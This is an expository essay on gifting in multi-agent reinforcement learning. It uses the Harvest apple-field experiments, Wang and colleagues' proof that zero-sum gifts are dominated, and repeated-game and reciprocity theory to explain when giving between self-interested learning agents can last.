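# Why learning agents stop giving reward to one another, and what would make giving last

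## Gifts between learning agents and the claim that giving cannot last

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, gifting lets one learning agent pass reward to another as one of its actions. Lupu and Precup (2020) introduced it in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated ten agents in a field of apples, where each agent could gather apples for itself or send some reward to whichever agents stood in front of it. The agents gave early in training, but the rate of giving then fell towards zero under all three gifting rules they tried.

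Their explanation comes from game theory. The best response for any single agent, they wrote, is to "selfishly take advantage of others' generosity" while it concentrates on gathering more apples. They then asked "what would it take for agents to not defect" and to settle into giving instead. They took part of an answer from biology, where reciprocity needs many occasions for giving and some way to spot cheats.

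Lupu and Precup offered the explanation as an intuition, without proof. It is also narrower than the claim that giving cannot last, because it compares the options of a single agent while the others go on giving. Showing that the whole group would end up giving nothing requires further argument.

### How the agents learn

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The standard terms used here follow the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024). A policy is the function an agent uses to pick actions from what it observes, such as "walk towards the nearest apple". An episode is one run of the environment from its starting state to its end. The return is the sum of the rewards an agent collects during an episode,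 so an agent that eats 60 apples worth 1 each, and neither gives nor receives gifts, has a return of 60.

Each of Lupu and Precup's agents had its own Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates from the agent's current view how much reward will follow each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except in a fraction of steps, when it acts at random to explore. This fraction starts at 1 and shrinks during training, so the earliest gifts are made at random. Giving can continue after the random phase only if, in at least some situations, it comes to have the highest estimate.

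Researchers call such agents self-interested, which means only that each agent's learning algorithm counts the rewards delivered to that agent and no others. The agents also learn independently. As Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, each agent treats the others as part of its environment and does not reason about what they are learning. A gift may well change what its recipient learns to do, but the giver's algorithm does not represent that change as a consequence of the gift.

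The phrase "shared reward" can mislead here because in much of the literature it means a single team reward. Albrecht and colleagues use "common reward" and "shared reward" interchangeably for the case in which all agents receive identical rewards, as when every robot in a warehouse scores whenever any robot completes an order. No agent can free-ride on such a reward at the others' expense, and a gift would be pointless because no agent has anything the others lack. Gifting applies when each agent has its own reward and may give part of it away.

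### Best responses and social dilemmas

The Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players who choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, has nearly all the ideas that the claim about giving relies on. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use (the row player's comes first), it looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

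A best response is the choice that gives an agent the highest return, given what all the others do. Defecting is the best response both to a cooperator, where it returns 4 instead of 3, and to a defector, where it returns 1 instead of 0. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominated, meaning that it does worse than defection whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. The only one here is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, when mutual cooperation would have given each 3.

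An action can be a best response without dominating the alternatives. In the Stag Hunt, another game in the same paper, two hunters who cooperate get 4 each, a lone cooperator gets 0, the player who deserts a cooperator gets 3, and two defectors get 1 each. The best response to a cooperator is to cooperate and the best response to a defector is to defect, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, though both players do better under cooperation. If giving is strictly dominated, no change in the other agents' behaviour can make it a best response, but if keeping is the best response only to some ways of playing, giving may be the best response to others.

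The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are both social dilemmas, in which agents have reason to defect but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Leibo and colleagues define a social dilemma by four conditions on the payoffs, where *R* is the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *S* for cooperating with a defector and *T* for defecting against a cooperator. The first three conditions are *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*. The fourth is that agents have at least one motive to defect, greed (*T* > *R*) or fear (*P* > *S*). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives and is the stricter case, because defecting gives an agent a higher reward whatever its partner does. The Stag Hunt has only the fear motive.

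For larger groups, *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, replaces the four payoffs with two curves. They show the average payoffs of a cooperating policy and a defecting policy for each number of other agents that cooperate. The payoff must be higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. An agent has reason to defect wherever the defectors' curve is above the cooperators'.

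Free-riding means benefiting from what other agents give up without giving up a share oneself, as when a household enjoys its neighbours' fireworks but never buys any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases in which people contribute a resource from cases in which they hold back from doing harm, such as polluting. In Harvest, the apple field, an agent contributes when it gives a gift and holds back when it leaves an apple on the ground so that more apples can grow beside it.

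Cooperation is a single choice in a payoff table, but Leibo and colleagues point out that in a simulated world with many steps it is a property of a policy, and usually a matter of degree. An agent that gives once in a thousand steps does not have a giving policy, and a random gift early in training is not evidence of any policy.

### The Harvest environment

The field of apples comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), and Lupu and Precup rebuilt it for their experiments. Ten agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps per episode, and each sees only a part of the map in front of it. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

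Apples grow back only near other apples. In the original version, the chance that an empty apple site refills in a given step depends on the number of apples within two squares of it: 10 per cent with more than four, 5 per cent with three or four, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none. An empty site therefore takes about ten steps on average to refill when it has more than four apples nearby, and about a hundred when it has only one. Once an agent eats the last apple of a patch, the patch stays bare until the episode ends.

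Suppose that an agent comes upon such a last apple, that leaving it would let the patch yield five more over the rest of the episode, and that all ten agents are equally likely to pick those five. Eating the apple earns the agent 1 now. Leaving it earns the agent half an apple on average, and even that is optimistic, since the next agent to pass may eat it. For the group, restraint (taking less than would bring the most reward immediately, so that the resource can regrow) yields five apples instead of one. These numbers are invented, but Perolat and colleagues describe the same mechanism. Agents keep taking as long as their own share of the damage is smaller than their gain, and taking is then typically the dominant choice. The presence of other agents causes the problem, since a single agent trained alone on a small map in their experiments learned to harvest sustainably.

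Agents also have a tagging beam. A hit removes the target from the field for 25 steps but gives neither agent a reward or penalty. The tagged agent misses the apples and any gifts it would have received in that time, while the others have one fewer competitor.

Lupu and Precup added a gifting beam with the same range. They define a gift as a reward that one agent receives as the direct and immediate effect of another agent's deliberate action, separate from any reward the environment gives the recipient. Each use of the beam sends a gift of value 1, split equally among all the other agents in range, so if there are four, each receives 0.25.

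### Who pays for a gift

The rules that Lupu and Precup compared differ in where this 1 comes from.

Under the zero-sum rule it comes from the giver, which takes an immediate penalty of 1 and may give as often as it likes. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, put a simplified version into a formula, in which a gift goes to all the other agents and not just to those in a beam. If agent *i* gives an amount *g*ᵢ and there are *N* agents, gifting changes its payoff by

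σᵢ = −*g*ᵢ + (1/(*N* − 1)) Σ *g*ⱼ, with the sum running over all agents *j* other than *i*.

These changes sum to zero across all agents. The game as a whole does not become zero-sum, because the number of apples still depends on how everyone behaves.

The fixed-budget rule gives every agent an allowance of 40 at the start of each episode. Each gift uses 1, and when the allowance runs out the agent can give no more until the next episode. An agent cannot give to itself and incurs no penalty for giving. Under the replenishable budget, an agent starts with no allowance and earns 1 for every 2 apples it collects, so 60 apples would allow 30 gifts. Gifts received do not add to the allowance. Lupu and Precup excluded them so that agents could not keep refilling each other's allowances by passing gifts back and forth.

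Zero-sum gifts on their own do not create a social dilemma. If all ten agents give 1 and each gets 1 back, they end up where they would have been had nobody given, so universal giving beats universal keeping only if the gifts change what happens to the apples, for example by rewarding restraint. Budgeted gifts do increase the total reward, by up to 400 per episode under the fixed rule, but an agent gains nothing by keeping its allowance. Giving a budgeted gift only uses up a step in which the agent could have walked towards an apple. "Taking advantage of others' generosity" therefore means saving reward in the zero-sum case and saving time in the budgeted ones, and the argument for stopping is much weaker when an agent saves only time.

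Later designs can let an agent give and move in the same step. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) keeps the zero-sum and fixed-budget rules but makes gifting a separate yes-or-no decision alongside the agent's ordinary action. Under the fixed-budget rule, an agent that gives then loses neither reward nor time, and only has less left in its budget for later gifts.

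### What an agent can know about the others

In Lupu and Precup's version of Harvest, the agents cannot see one another's actions and all look alike. This design was meant to let the method scale, because learning to treat each of the nine other agents differently quickly becomes unmanageable. Albrecht and colleagues compare settings where agents' actions are hidden to a market in which traders see prices but not one another's orders, and have to infer who did what from how things change.

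An agent that receives a gift gains reward but cannot tell which agent sent it, and it cannot recognise the sender when they meet again. This rules out conditional giving, in which an agent gives only to those that have given before. Giving in response to restraint may still be possible, since an agent might see another standing beside an uneaten apple and send it a gift there and then, but it could not keep a record of who had behaved well over time. An agent that never gives is as likely to receive the next gift as one that gives constantly, provided that both are in range.

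### Whether stopping pays, and what would change that

Stopping is a best response if, with the other agents' policies held fixed, an agent's return from keeping its reward is at least as high as its return from giving. A decline in giving during training does not show this on its own. The giver of a zero-sum gift is penalised in the same step, whereas any benefit comes later and through other agents' behaviour, so a learning algorithm might well drop an action that would have raised the agent's return in the long run.

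Leibo and colleagues use a more direct test, in which they play trained policies of each kind against one another and enter the resulting returns in a payoff table. Perolat and colleagues ran a similar comparison for the tagging beam in Harvest. Late in training, policies that used the beam earned more than policies that did not, regardless of how many other agents used it, although the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not use it. Lupu and Precup's claim about gifts relies instead on intuition and on the falling rates of giving. However, Wang and colleagues proved that giving is strictly dominated when gifts are zero-sum and the game is played once.

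The best response depends on the rules, which set how often the agents meet, whether they can recognise one another, how much the giver loses by giving and how much the gift is worth to the recipient. Wang and colleagues note that when a game repeats, new equilibria can appear in which one agent's policy depends on receiving a gift. Their proof does not cover that case, and Harvest is not a one-shot game, since each episode lasts a thousand steps.

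Even if a rule made giving a best response, learning agents might not learn to give. In Wang and colleagues' medium-risk Stag Hunt, hunting together is an equilibrium and gives both players their highest reward, but only 8.6 per cent of 1,024 training runs without gifts ended in that equilibrium.

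## Theory of a single round: why keeping the reward is the best response

Wang and colleagues start from any game in which the players choose once and at the same time, and they add gifts to it. Player *i* has a set of actions, such as hunting and foraging, and earns μᵢ(*s*) when the players' actions together are *s*. In the extended game the player also picks a gift *g*ᵢ from a list of permitted amounts, which must include zero and may not include anything negative. A choice in the extended game is therefore a pair, such as "hunt and give 10" or "forage and give nothing". The player's payoff is what the original game pays it plus the change from gifting given in the previous section:

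μᵢ(*s*) − *g*ᵢ + (1/(*N* − 1)) Σ *g*ⱼ.

The player's own gift, *g*ᵢ, appears in this formula once, with a minus sign. The first term depends only on the players' actions, and the last depends only on what the others give. Because everyone chooses at the same time, the others cannot change their actions or gifts in response to *g*ᵢ.

### The proof

Lemma 1 states that any action combined with a gift is strictly dominated by the same action without one. The proof is that if a player takes the action *s*ᵢ and gives nothing, instead of giving some positive amount *g*ᵢ, its payoff is higher by exactly *g*ᵢ, whatever the others do.

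Under the lemma, giving can still earn a player more than some other choices. In Wang and colleagues' Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 2 each and a forager earns 1. A player who hunts with a partner and gives away 0.5 is left with 1.5, which is more than foraging would have earned but less than the 2 from hunting and giving nothing.

Giving is strictly dominated, so it is never a best response, and nobody gives anything in a Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues state this as Corollary 1 for pure strategies, in which each player settles on a single choice. It also holds when players randomise, because a player always raises their expected payoff by moving probability from an action with a gift to the same action without one.

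Proposition 1 adds that the pure-strategy equilibria of the extended game match those of the original game one to one. An equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium in the extended game when every action is paired with a gift of zero. A player cannot gain by changing its action, because the actions already formed an equilibrium, and adding a gift only reduces its reward by the amount of the gift, whether or not it also changes its action. Conversely, an equilibrium of the extended game contains no gifts, by the corollary. Its actions must also form an equilibrium of the original game, since a player who could gain by switching actions there could make the same switch in the extended game.

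Zero-sum gifts therefore cannot make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, and they cannot stop mutual foraging from being an equilibrium of the Stag Hunt. They may still affect which of several equilibria learning agents reach, and Wang and colleagues examine this in their Stag Hunt simulations.

The lemma depends only on what happens to the giver. It would also hold if the gift went to a single neighbour, or only to the agents in range of a beam, as in Harvest. It would hold even for a net-positive gift, which is worth more to the recipient than what the giver loses.

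### An example with three agents

Suppose agents A, B and C share a patch of apples and each chooses once between restraint and taking. If all three show restraint, each earns 5. An agent that takes raises its own earnings by 1 and lowers each of the others' earnings by 1. Taking is therefore the dominant choice, but when all three take, each earns 5 + 1 − 2 = 4.

Now let each agent also give either nothing or 2, split equally between the other two. If all three take, A's payoff depends on the gifts as follows:

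| | A keeps | A gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither B nor C gives** | 4 | 2 |
| **One of them gives** | 5 | 3 |
| **Both give** | 6 | 4 |

Keeping is better by 2 in every row. If all three give, each ends up with 4, exactly as if none had given.

A cannot use its gift to induce B to show restraint, because A has to commit to the gift without knowing what B will do. When A and C take, B earns 3 by showing restraint and 4 by taking. A gift from A raises these rewards to 4 and 5, so B still does better by taking. If A could wait and give only after seeing restraint, the agents would be playing a different game, one with at least two stages.

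With two actions and two gift sizes, each agent has four choices, so the three agents have 64 possible combinations. In the only equilibrium, all three take and keep. Even if all three showed restraint and gave, A could raise its payoff from 5 to 7 by keeping its gift, and to 8 by taking as well.

### Gifts that cost time

An agent in Harvest also spends a step on each gift, so it loses about 0.1 of an apple if it would otherwise have eaten one every ten steps. With a zero-sum gift, it then loses about 1.1 in total if someone is in range to receive it. The lost time adds to the loss in Wang and colleagues' formula, so keeping the reward is slightly more attractive than the lemma implies.

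Under the two budget rules, giving uses only the giver's time, so the giver's payoff no longer contains the term −*g*ᵢ. The proof depends on that term and therefore does not apply. If giving took no time either, an agent would earn the same whether it gave or not. Both choices would be best responses, and each equilibrium of the original game would become many, one for each possible set of givers. With ten agents and a single permitted gift size, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equilibria for each original one.

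Giving takes a step that could be spent gathering, which breaks this tie in favour of gathering, but only when there is something to gather. An agent waiting beside a bare patch loses nothing by giving away its allowance, and under the fixed budget it can give all of it in 40 idle steps out of 1,000. Keeping is still a best response in those steps, as Lupu and Precup claimed, but so is giving, so the claim cannot explain why an agent would choose one over the other. Lupu and Precup also report that agents with an empty budget sometimes used the gift action to wait. This kept the measured rate of giving slightly above zero under the budget rules, although these actions transferred no reward.

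*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* makes giving a separate decision, as in Wang and colleagues' extended game, so giving takes almost no time away from other actions. Pairs of agents, which used simulated quantum circuits in place of neural networks, played 50 rounds per episode with gifts of 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they soon gave up zero-sum gifts, while budgeted gifts continued at a higher but fluctuating rate. This is roughly what the theory would predict, because a zero-sum gift is a definite loss to the giver and a budgeted gift makes almost no difference. In the Stag Hunt, agents eventually abandoned gifts under both rules, most clearly under the zero-sum one. Near-indifference is also compatible with agents abandoning budgeted gifts, so the experiments test the prediction for zero-sum gifts better than the one for budgeted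 gifts.

### The two rules as games

The zero-sum and budget rules also differ in what happens when everyone gives. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of ten agents gathers one apple per ten steps, which comes to 100 over an episode. Sending 40 gifts takes 40 steps and costs an agent about 4 apples. If all ten agents do this and every gift reaches someone, each receives 40 on average. The table shows the return of one agent, with the gifts of the others spread evenly:

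| | The other nine give 40 each | The other nine give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-sum rule: agent gives 40** | 96 | 56 |
| **Zero-sum rule: agent keeps** | 140 | 100 |
| **Fixed budget: agent gives 40** | 136 | 96 |
| **Fixed budget: agent keeps** | 140 | 100 |

Under the zero-sum rule, each agent ends up with 96 if everyone gives and 100 if nobody does, because the gifts cancel out but the time spent giving is still lost.

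Under the fixed budget, each agent ends with 136 instead of 100 if everyone gives, but each would earn 4 more by not giving. Giving is therefore itself a social dilemma. The replenishable budget is similar. An agent that gathers at this rate and gives whenever it can would lose about 5 apples by sending about 48 gifts, and would receive about 48 if the others did the same.

In the budgeted case, an agent gains little by stopping, only 4 out of 140. A net-positive gift that took 1 from the giver and gave the recipients 2 would leave everyone with the same 136 under universal giving (100 − 4 − 40 + 80). But an agent that kept its reward while the others gave would earn 180, so it would gain 44 by free-riding instead of 4. Two mechanisms can therefore offer a group the same benefit from giving but differ greatly in how much each agent gains by stopping.

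The total is higher under the budget rule because it includes gifts; the agents in the illustration eat slightly fewer apples than before. Lupu and Precup warn that with a large enough budget, agents might neglect the environment's own rewards. In the illustration, the rate of gathering is also fixed. If agents are harvesting a field too fast, time spent on gifts might let more apples regrow, and the group could then lose less from that time than the individual does.

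### When others react to a gift

The proof varies one player's gift while holding the other players' choices fixed. This is how a best response is tested when everybody chooses only once, but if play continues, it requires assuming that nobody's later behaviour depends on whether that player gave.

The assumption is plausible for Lupu and Precup's agents once training has stopped. Each agent chooses its actions from a picture of the area in front of it and, under the budget rules, the size of its own allowance. A received gift changes neither, so the recipient will act the same with or without it unless the gifting beam is visible in the picture. If a trained policy that sends zero-sum gifts is changed only to stand still whenever it would have given, the agent is in the same places and the other agents act as before, but its return is higher by 1 for every gift that would have reached someone.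 The lemma's conclusion therefore extends to zero-sum gifts over a whole episode of Harvest, as long as the policies are fixed.

The assumption fails during training, because gifts can change what their recipients learn to do. If gifts taught other agents to leave isolated apples alone, for example, the giver might gain more reward from the extra apples than it gave away. The proof does not rule this out. Whether giving pays off in this way depends on how large the benefit is and how much of it reaches the giver.

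### A known last round

Repetition lets players react to one another, but it may not sustain giving if they know when the game will end. Suppose that two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with zero-sum gifts ten times, see each other's actions and gifts, and know that the tenth round is the last. The standard argument that they will never give is backward induction, which *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) sets out for repeated games in general. Nothing follows the tenth round, so it is in effect a single round, and both agents will defect and keep their reward whatever happened earlier. A gift in the ninth round therefore cannot improve the tenth, so the agents should treat the ninth as a single round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

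The conclusion concerns subgame perfect equilibria, in which the players' strategies form an equilibrium after every history, including those in which someone has departed from the plan. This rules out threats that a player would have no reason to carry out.

The argument works only if the last round can end in just one way. Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, give the textbook result that if each player has only one possible equilibrium payoff in the single-round game, then the players are in a single-round equilibrium in every round. They also show that this condition is not necessary. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets the condition, and it still does when players can make zero-sum gifts, because the gifts add no equilibria.

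If the single-round game has several equilibria with different payoffs, the players can use the last round to reward or punish earlier play. In Yang and Rinard's simplest example, one player could get 3 in the first of two rounds but accepts 2, and both players then play a second-round equilibrium that gives it 3. If it took 3 in the first round, they would instead play an equilibrium that gives it 1, so it would gain 1 in the first round and lose 2 in the second. The threat is credible because both ways of playing the second round are equilibria.

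The same construction can support a gift. Let two agents play Wang and colleagues' Stag Hunt twice, with hunting together worth 2 to each and foraging together worth 1. In the first round both hunt and agent A gives agent B 0.5. In the second they hunt again if A gave, and forage if it did not. A earns 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 by giving and 2 + 1 = 3 by keeping, so giving is now a best response, although it would be strictly dominated in either round alone. This works only if B can see the gift. One weakness is that foraging hurts B as much as A, so after a missing gift both would be better off if they agreed to overlook it.

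Players can achieve much more in longer games. In another of Yang and Rinard's examples, the best single-round equilibrium pays each player 2, but the players can earn 3 in every round except the last two by threatening to move to a worse equilibrium. Over ten rounds, each earns 28 instead of at most 20. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, had already proved more generally that, under weak conditions, the average payoffs in a sufficiently long finite game can come close to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own.

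Budgeted gifts can also, in principle, keep backward induction from ruling out cooperation, because a giver who loses nothing is indifferent in the last round. Suppose that two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section twice, and that each can give 2 from an allowance in the second round without losing any time. Both cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, and each then gives only if the other cooperated in the first. An agent that defects in the first round gains 1 but misses a gift of 2. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, but only because each agent is indifferent between giving and keeping its allowance. If giving lost an agent even a little time, both would keep their allowances in the last round, and cooperation in the first would collapse.

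Cooperation can fail even in a game that never ends. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe a Prisoner's Dilemma without a last round, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives 0. The discount factor, which is the weight players put on the next round's reward relative to this round's, falls towards one half as the game goes on. Late in the game, all future rounds together count for about as much as one present round, so a player who defects gives up about 2 in future reward. If defecting against a cooperator gives 5, the immediate gain is 3, and the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. If it gives 4, the gain is only 2, and cooperation can last when the discount factor falls slowly enough. On their account, cooperation depends on a severe enough threat in the later part of the game, which requires that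 part to have more than one equilibrium.

Salizzoni and colleagues list other solutions that economists have studied, such as uncertainty about when the game will end or about the other players. They propose using deposits, which a neutral intermediary returns to each player at the end unless that player has deviated.

Some philosophers have also questioned whether the players would reason this way, because backward induction requires them to expect defection in the next round even after a long run of cooperation. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends the reasoning for ideally rational and well-informed players but stresses that it implies little about ordinary, imperfect ones.

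The learning agents discussed so far do not reason backwards from the end of an episode. They could reach the same result by trial and error, learning first that gifts in the last round never benefit the giver and then that gifts in the round before it do not either, but only if they could recognise the last round. Lupu and Precup describe no step counter among their agents' observations. The agents in the quantum experiments observe the previous actions and, under the budget rule, their remaining allowance, but not the round number. The immediate penalty for giving is a simpler explanation for why the agents stopped making zero-sum gifts.

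## Theory of repeated play between two agents: when a gift pays for itself

A gift that is a pure loss in a single round can still benefit the giver if it changes what the recipient does later. Biologists studied this possibility long before anyone simulated gifts between learning agents. They wanted to explain why some animals help others that are not their relatives, when animals that take help and give none should do better. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, introduced the idea that an organism may temporarily lower its own fitness to raise another's because it can expect help in return. Lupu and Precup apply this idea to learning agents by replacing fitness with reward.

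### Six conditions for reciprocity

Stephens (1996), in *Modelling Reciprocal Altruism*, lists the conditions that biologists had mostly left implicit. The first four define reciprocal altruism:

1. Helping lowers the helper's fitness compared with some selfish alternative.
2. Helping raises the recipient's fitness compared with that of individuals who get no help.
3. The helper does not depend on receiving an immediate benefit.
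4. The first three conditions apply to both individuals.

For reciprocal altruism to evolve, at least two more must hold:

5. The individuals have a mechanism for detecting cheaters (taken up by Lupu and Precup).
6. They have a large, indefinite number of opportunities to exchange help (taken up by Lupu and Precup).

Stephens stresses that even all six do not guarantee that reciprocity will evolve. The outcome also depends on, among other things, how often individuals cooperate and which other strategies are in the population.

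A zero-sum gift clearly meets the first condition, but a budgeted gift barely meets it because the giver loses only time. Lupu and Precup therefore call budgeted giving altruistic "to a lesser extent".

The mechanism for detecting cheaters can be very simple, and Stephens thinks plain conditioning would be enough. With only two agents, each has to notice whether the other gave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biological Altruism* add that reciprocity may evolve without individual recognition if each animal deals with only one or a few others in its lifetime, though recognition is much harder to do without when each deals with many.

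Lupu and Precup consider the sixth condition easy to satisfy because a typical training run contains so many frames. But the calculation below depends on how much weight an agent gives to its next meeting with the same partner, and a long run does not make that weight large.

### The threshold for returning gifts

The simplest model is the repeated donation game, described in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*. In every round, two players decide at the same time whether to give. A player who gives loses *c*, and the other player gains *b*. If both give, each earns *b* − *c*, and if neither gives, each earns 0.

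Suppose that your partner gives in every round until you refuse once, and then never gives again. Let δ be the discount factor, which applies again for each further round, so that a reward of 1 two rounds away counts for δ² now. If you always give, your total is

(*b* − *c*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ).

If you refuse now, you receive *b* in this round and nothing afterwards. There is no point in giving again later, because your partner will not respond. Giving is therefore a best response when

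(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

Putting off the refusal changes nothing, since you would face the same comparison in every later round.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold is one third:

| δ | Always give | Refuse now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 3 |

Adding 1 to every payoff in this example produces the Prisoner's Dilemma that Leibo and colleagues use, so cooperation there has the same threshold. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the repeated payoffs for any two-player game of this form. Two players who keep cooperating each earn *R*/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the probability of another round. A player who defects on a partner that then stops cooperating earns *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating therefore earns at least as much as defecting when *w* ≥ (*T* −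 *R*)/(*T* − *P*). In the donation game, this threshold is *c*/*b*.

The chance of another round thus has the same role as the discount factor. If the players discount the future and may also part at any time, δ is the product of the discount factor and the chance of another round. Stephens notes that a game with continuation probability *w* lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, which is one and a half rounds at the threshold of one third. So when the receiver gains three times what the giver loses, reciprocity does not need many meetings, as long as the players don't know which one will be their last.

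For agents in a simulated world, the relevant δ is the weight on the next exchange with the same partner, which may be many steps away. It depends on how steeply the agent discounts and how often the two meet, not on how long they train. Suppose an agent discounts by 1 per cent per step, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. If two agents meet every 50 steps, δ is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and reciprocity can work. If they meet every 200 steps, δ is about 0.13, which is too low for reciprocity to work.

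What a partner notices about the other player matters as much as how soon the two meet again. *Evolution of Cooperation*, which compares reciprocity with kin selection, replaces the chance of another round with the chance that a player knows its opponent's strategy from earlier experience. The threshold is again *c*/*b*, so in the example players would have to know their opponent's strategy in more than a third of their encounters.

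Lehmann and Keller (2006), in *The evolution of cooperation and altruism*, combine these requirements in one inequality. Reciprocity is favoured when ω*m*β*B* > *C*, where *B* and *C* are the benefit and cost of helping, ω is the chance of meeting again, *m* is the chance of knowing what the partner did last time, and β is how strongly the partner responds to it. With *B* = 3 and *C* = 1, the product ω*m*β must exceed one third. If ω = 0.9, *m* = 0.5 and β = 0.8, the product is 0.36, which is just enough. If *m* drops to 0.4, the product falls to 0.29 and reciprocity is no longer favoured, even though none of the three values is very low.

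### When the gift is worth no more than it costs

For zero-sum gifts, *b* = *c* and the threshold becomes 1, which no agent that discounts the future at all can meet, however patient it is. Gifts of 1 in both directions cancel out, so an agent loses nothing when mutual giving ends, and refusing to give saves it 1 immediately.

If the two agents have the same δ and gifts affect only the agents' reward, no equilibrium contains a gift, even with more forgiving partners or gifts of varying size. Each agent can guarantee itself a total of at least zero from any round onwards by never giving. The two totals add up to zero, because whatever one agent loses the other gains, so in an equilibrium both must be exactly zero from every round onwards. If an agent keeps a gift it was supposed to give, it saves that amount at once and can still guarantee itself at least zero afterwards, which is all it would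 have got after giving. The agent therefore does better by keeping the gift, so a plan that includes one cannot be an equilibrium.

Lehmann and Keller's inequality gives the same result. When *B* = *C*, the product ω*m*β would have to exceed 1, which is impossible because none of its three factors can exceed 1.

Animals escape this result because the same thing can be worth different amounts to different individuals. Stephens discusses vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for hungry companions. The same amount of blood is worth more to a starving bat than to a well-fed one, so the gift raises their combined fitness even though it is zero-sum in blood. The reinforcement-learning agents discussed here have nothing like hunger. A reward of 1 adds 1 to an agent's return whether the agent has already collected 5 apples or 100. Lupu and Precup point out that their zero-sum rule assumes that giver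 and recipient value the gift equally.

### Paying for restraint

Zero-sum gifts can last if the giver gets something in return that is worth more to it than the recipient loses by providing it. In a field of apples, the obvious thing to provide is restraint. Suppose agent B finds the last apple in a patch. B loses 1 unit of reward by leaving it, but the patch then yields three more apples, and agent A, which lives nearby, collects them.

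Suppose that when B shows restraint, B loses a reward of *k* and A gains a reward of *v*. After seeing the restraint, A gives B a gift of *g* in the same round. If A ever fails to give the gift, B never shows restraint again.

B gains *g* − *k* in each round, so restraint is worth its while when *g* ≥ *k*. A has to decide whether to pay at a moment when it has already had the benefit of B's restraint in this round. Paying costs *g* now but preserves a gain of *v* − *g* in every later round. A will pay if

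δ(*v* − *g*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *g*, which simplifies to *g* ≤ δ*v*.

The exchange therefore holds when *k* ≤ *g* ≤ δ*v*.

With *v* = 3, *k* = 1 and δ = 0.9, any gift between 1 and 2.7 can support the exchange. A gift of 2 leaves each agent with a gain of 1 per round. With δ = 0.3, A will give at most 0.9, which is less than the 1 that B loses, so no gift can support the exchange. Some gift can support it whenever δ ≥ *k*/*v*, which is one third here. This is the same threshold as in the donation game, except that *k* and *v* are the cost and benefit of restraint, not of the gift.

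Restraint creates a surplus of *v* − *k* = 2 per round, and the gift itself only divides that surplus between A and B. These calculations are standard in the theory of repeated games and would be the same for a firm paying a supplier after delivery. Because B receives the gift within the round, the arrangement is closer to trade than to reciprocal altruism in Stephens's sense, which excludes help that depends on an immediate benefit.

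The order of the two acts determines which agent has to be patient. If A gives first and B shows restraint afterwards, B is tempted to keep the gift without showing restraint. A is willing to give up to *v*, while B needs *k* ≤ δ*g*, so the gift must lie between *k*/δ and *v*. At δ = 0.9, the gift must be between about 1.1 and 3. At δ = 0.3, B would require about 3.3 and A would offer no more than 3, so the exchange fails in this order too.

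Harvest mixes the two cases, because an apple B has spared is still on the ground after A has paid for it, and B could come back and eat it. So A is paying partly for restraint it has seen and partly for future restraint. Lupu and Precup believe their zero-sum agents used gifts to encourage restraint for part of their training, but those agents could not recognise one another, so they could not have kept up an arrangement like the one between A and B.

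### Taking turns, and the stability of Tit-for-Tat

Stopping for good after one refusal makes the algebra easy but would be a poor strategy in practice, particularly among agents that sometimes act at random. If two agents use this strategy and each misses 1 per cent of its gifts by accident, they have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 50 rounds without a breakdown.

Tit-for-Tat, a milder strategy, gives in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Against it, a player who refuses once and then gives again earns *b* in the first round and −*c* in the second, after which mutual giving resumes. Steady giving would have earned *b* − *c* in both rounds. With the second round weighted by δ, steady giving earns at least as much when δ ≥ *c*/*b*, the same threshold as before. But after a single mistaken refusal, two Tit-for-Tat players take turns refusing until another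 mistake breaks the pattern.

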